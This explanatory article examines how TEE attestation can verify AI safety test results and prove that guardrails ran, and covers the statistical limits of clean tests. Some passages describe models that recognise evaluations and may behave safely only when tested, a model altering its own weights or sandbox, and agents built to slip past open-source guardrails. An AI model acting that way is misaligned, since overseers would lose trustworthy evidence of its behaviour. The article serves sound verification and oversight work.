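Suppose the clinic software company has evidence that every answer came from the exact weights its provider promised. The company then knows which model wrote each answer, but not whether that model invents drug doses or gives dangerous advice when a patient words a question in a certain way.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the weights hash also covers an adapter, a small addition meant to make the model more robust. The hash would match even if the adapter didn't work.

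Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is honest, so evidence about its behaviour has to come from running it. Researchers have tried to connect this evidence to attestation by signing test results together with a hash of the model's weights, and by proving that a safety filter checked each answer.

### Signing a test result together with the model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running safety tests inside a TEE. Their design is for a developer who won't hand over the weights and an auditor who won't show the developer the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. It works like this:

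1. A TEE starts known software, generates a key pair and publishes an attestation report containing the public key.
2. The developer checks the report and sends the encrypted weights. The auditor also checks it, and sends the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test program can tamper with the rest of the software.
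4. The TEE signs a hash of the weights, a hash of the test and the score. It publishes the result in a transparency log and shuts down.

When the provider later offers the model to customers, another TEE downloads this result, hashes the weights it receives and stops if the hash differs from the one in the result. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the weights hash and the score. If an answer is harmful, the clinic software company can use this signed record to show a regulator that the test missed something.

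The signature in step 4 has to cover the score. Schnabl and colleagues describe it that way, but in their pseudocode the TEE signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. In a system built exactly from the pseudocode, someone could put a different score next to a genuine signature.

### Costs and scores in the prototype

The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It had no GPU, and memory was tight, so the researchers quantized the weights to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages from chatbot users). For comparison, they ran the same quantized model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

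| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10% but doubled the cost, because Amazon's system needs a larger machine, part of which stays outside the enclave. The paper's summary gives a cost of 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for a processor without a TEE. According to the prices in the table, the attested test cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

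The quantized model did about as badly outside the TEE, so the TEE doesn't explain the lower accuracy either. The researchers attribute the gap to the lower precision and a different context size, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

ToxicChat is the only one of the three benchmarks that directly measures harmful output. The attested run produced 12 toxic answers in 500, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1.2% to 4.2%. All the other toxicity results in the table fall within that range, so the test was too small to show whether quantization changed the model's safety. Only 1.78% of the prompts, or about nine in a test of 500, were jailbreaks (attempts to talk the model out of its rules). That is too few to show how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

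The design also allows a developer to test a quantized model and serve the full one. A TEE quantizes the model and signs the hashes of both versions, which proves that one came from the other. Schnabl and colleagues treat the quantized model's result as a valid approximation for the full model, but the two models' MMLU scores in their tests differ by 7.5 percentage points. The clinic software company should ask for a test result on the weights that will be used to answer its prompts.

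### Keeping the questions secret from the model's owner

The Llama test used a public model and public questions. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial in which both were confidential. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

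The aim was to prevent contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data and raise its score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for about half of the 31 models it examined. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's ordinary interface has to rely on the company's promise not to keep them, much like a customer with a ZDR contract.

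The trial used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100. Each side can first upload a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code. Both then check the attestation, upload the real versions and approve each other's code before anything runs. The side that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special powers.

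Code review is harder when the code is also secret. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data out of the machine, so a reviewer can accept the hidden parts without reading them.

AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. Its staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

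That guarantee was weaker in the trial than in the design:

| In the design | In the trial |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can rebuild the software and get the same measurement | Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, which use private signing keys |
| Hidden code can call only approved functions | Google's model server contained proprietary code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict this way |
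| Each side verifies the hardware evidence itself | Google's services signed and verified the attestation report |
| The cloud company has no stake in the test | Google owned both the cloud and the model |

AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The TEE.fail researchers extracted Intel's key without Intel's help, which contradicts the argument by Trask and colleagues that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break a TEE's confidentiality. Even so, a Google employee would have had to attack the hardware or exploit the uninspected code to read the questions, whereas in an ordinary test the company receives them in plaintext.

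The trial improved on the 2024 pilot, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of public data. But *Double Blind Evals* does not report Gemini's safety scores or the number of prompts, so it is evidence that such tests are possible but not that Gemini is safe. The stated overhead of less than 5% comes from an earlier NVIDIA article, not from measurements in the trial. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced joint research between OpenMined and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

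The researchers also speculate that attestation could restrain a model that tries to change its own weights or sandbox, because the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. An ordinary launch measurement would not trigger such a stop. At NEAR AI, the measurement stayed the same while an attacker's code ran inside the TEE.

### Which kinds of cheating an attested score prevents

A company that publishes a safety score in the usual way could have tested a different model, removed the hardest questions or made up the number. Readers could not tell. Attestation can rule out all of these if the hardware and the measured software are sound, and this is a substantial improvement for a customer or regulator who has no access to the model. Other ways of getting a good score remain open:

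| What the developer does | Whether an attested test prevents it |
| --- | --- |
| Tests one model and sells another | Yes, if evidence from the live service contains the same weights hash |
| Removes or changes questions | Yes, if the customer knows the hash of the approved test |
| Invents a score | Yes, if the signature covers the score |
| Trains the model on the questions | Only if the questions stayed secret until the test |
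| Tests many versions and publishes the best result | No, unless the rules require every run to be in the public log |
| Chooses an easy test | No |

As an example of selective publication, Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best score. The company could have used attestation to prove that this score was genuine.

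### No failures in 1,000 prompts

An attested test can be honest in every respect and still leave room for many failures. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 prompts against the clinic's model, and the signed result is zero harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

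(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The model could fail up to 3,000 times in a million similar requests and still be consistent with the test result. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 prompts are too few to show that. The auditor would need about three million prompts without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

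The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If a program judges the answers and catches only 54% of the harmful ones, as a filter discussed below did in one experiment, the bound rises to 0.3% / 0.54 ≈ 0.56%, or about 5,600 failures in a million.

It also assumes that customers' requests resemble the test prompts. For example, the test might use only short patient notes, while 5% of the clinic's real requests are long discharge letters. If the model made a dangerous mistake in one in ten of those letters, it would fail 5,000 times per million requests, and testing more short notes would not reveal those failures.

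The signed result should also include the generation settings, because they can affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled answers to one prompt from one model at two temperatures and found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A provider could therefore have a genuine result for the right weights and then serve the model at a temperature that makes harmful answers more likely.

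Auditors can get more out of a small test by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful answer, even if it didn't produce one in the test. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt runs once is

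1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

The riskiest prompts account for much of this chance. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a test to the higher ones they would expect among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. A TEE could run this analysis and sign the forecast, which would give customers more information than a count of zero. But the method still assumes that the test prompts and the real requests come from the same source, and a few unusual test prompts can distort the forecast.

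### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently in use. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

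These percentages make a clean result harder to interpret. They don't show that Opus 4.6 behaved worse elsewhere, since a model can recognise a test without cheating on it. But if a model recognised 800 of the 1,000 prompts and deliberately answered those safely, only the other 200 would show how it normally behaves. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be about 3 / 200 = 1.5%, or 15,000 failures in a million. If it did this for all 1,000, the test would give no bound on its behaviour in use. Keeping the questions secret from the developer doesn't solve this, because the model can still recognise that a prompt looks artificial.

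Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal workings. Attested tests could provide this, because the weights are already inside the TEE. An auditor's program could examine or alter the model's internal calculations without the auditor receiving a copy of the weights. The developer would have to be satisfied that the results didn't reveal too much.

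Nazeri and colleagues' main method is an example of what internal access allows. Their program looks for a pattern in the model's calculations that is associated with harmful answers, and uses it to guide a search for such answers. It then adds up the probabilities that the unaltered model gives to the harmful answers found. If the judge of harmfulness is right, the total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a harmful answer to the prompt being tested. The method can therefore prove that a model is less safe than a clean test suggests, but not that it is safe.

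### Proving that a filter checked the answer

Since no test covers every request, many developers add a guardrail, a program that checks an AI system's inputs, actions or answers and blocks those that break its rules. Users normally can't tell whether a guardrail ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for developers to prove that one ran without revealing the rest of their system.

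The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts it in a TEE, which measures both. The private agent, an AI system that can use tools, loads afterwards. All its messages and tool calls have to pass through the wrapper. For a user's message *x* and the answer *r*, the wrapper obtains an attestation report containing

*d* = H(*x*, *r*).

The user compares the measurement with the published wrapper and recalculates *d*. If both match, the approved guardrail program handled this answer to this message.

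The researchers tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The two guardrails they tried were Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | With proof | Ordinary server | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the answer (ToxicChat) | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
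| Loki check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the answer (factual questions) | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |
| Producing the attestation report | 0.10 s | None | |

Users can verify a report in about 5 ms. Jin and colleagues reported an average delay of 34%, which is tolerable in a chat. The server cost 18.5 times as much because the enclave needs far more memory, but still only $0.19 an hour. The researchers simulated attacks by changing a line of the guardrail ten times and altering the report and the answer 100 times each, and verification caught every change.

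A guardrail that runs exactly as attested can still let harmful text through. In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. At that rate, 46% of unsafe answers would reach users with a valid proof attached. Of the examples it flagged, 41% were safe. Because the guardrail has to be open source for users to check it, a dishonest developer can also study it and design an agent whose misleading answers get past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof with false advice. They warn that the proof "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

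In the prototype, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter. The attestation report therefore shows that the wrapper was programmed to request a safety verdict, but not which model gave it, the same problem as in the previous section. The prototype also sends the user's text to outside companies and isn't designed to hide it from the agent's developer, so a clinic could not use the system as it stands for confidential patient notes.

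In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signature covered the answer but not the question. If a patient asked about one dose and the agent replied "Yes, that dose is safe", the developer could show the same answer and proof under a question about a larger dose. The main design prevents this by including the question, *x*, in the signed hash.

The private agent might also exploit a bug in the wrapper to run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text, such as the agent's instructions, which the TEE never executes as code. They also advise users to insist on guardrails that have done well in public research and adversarial testing. Most users will depend on others to assess guardrails.
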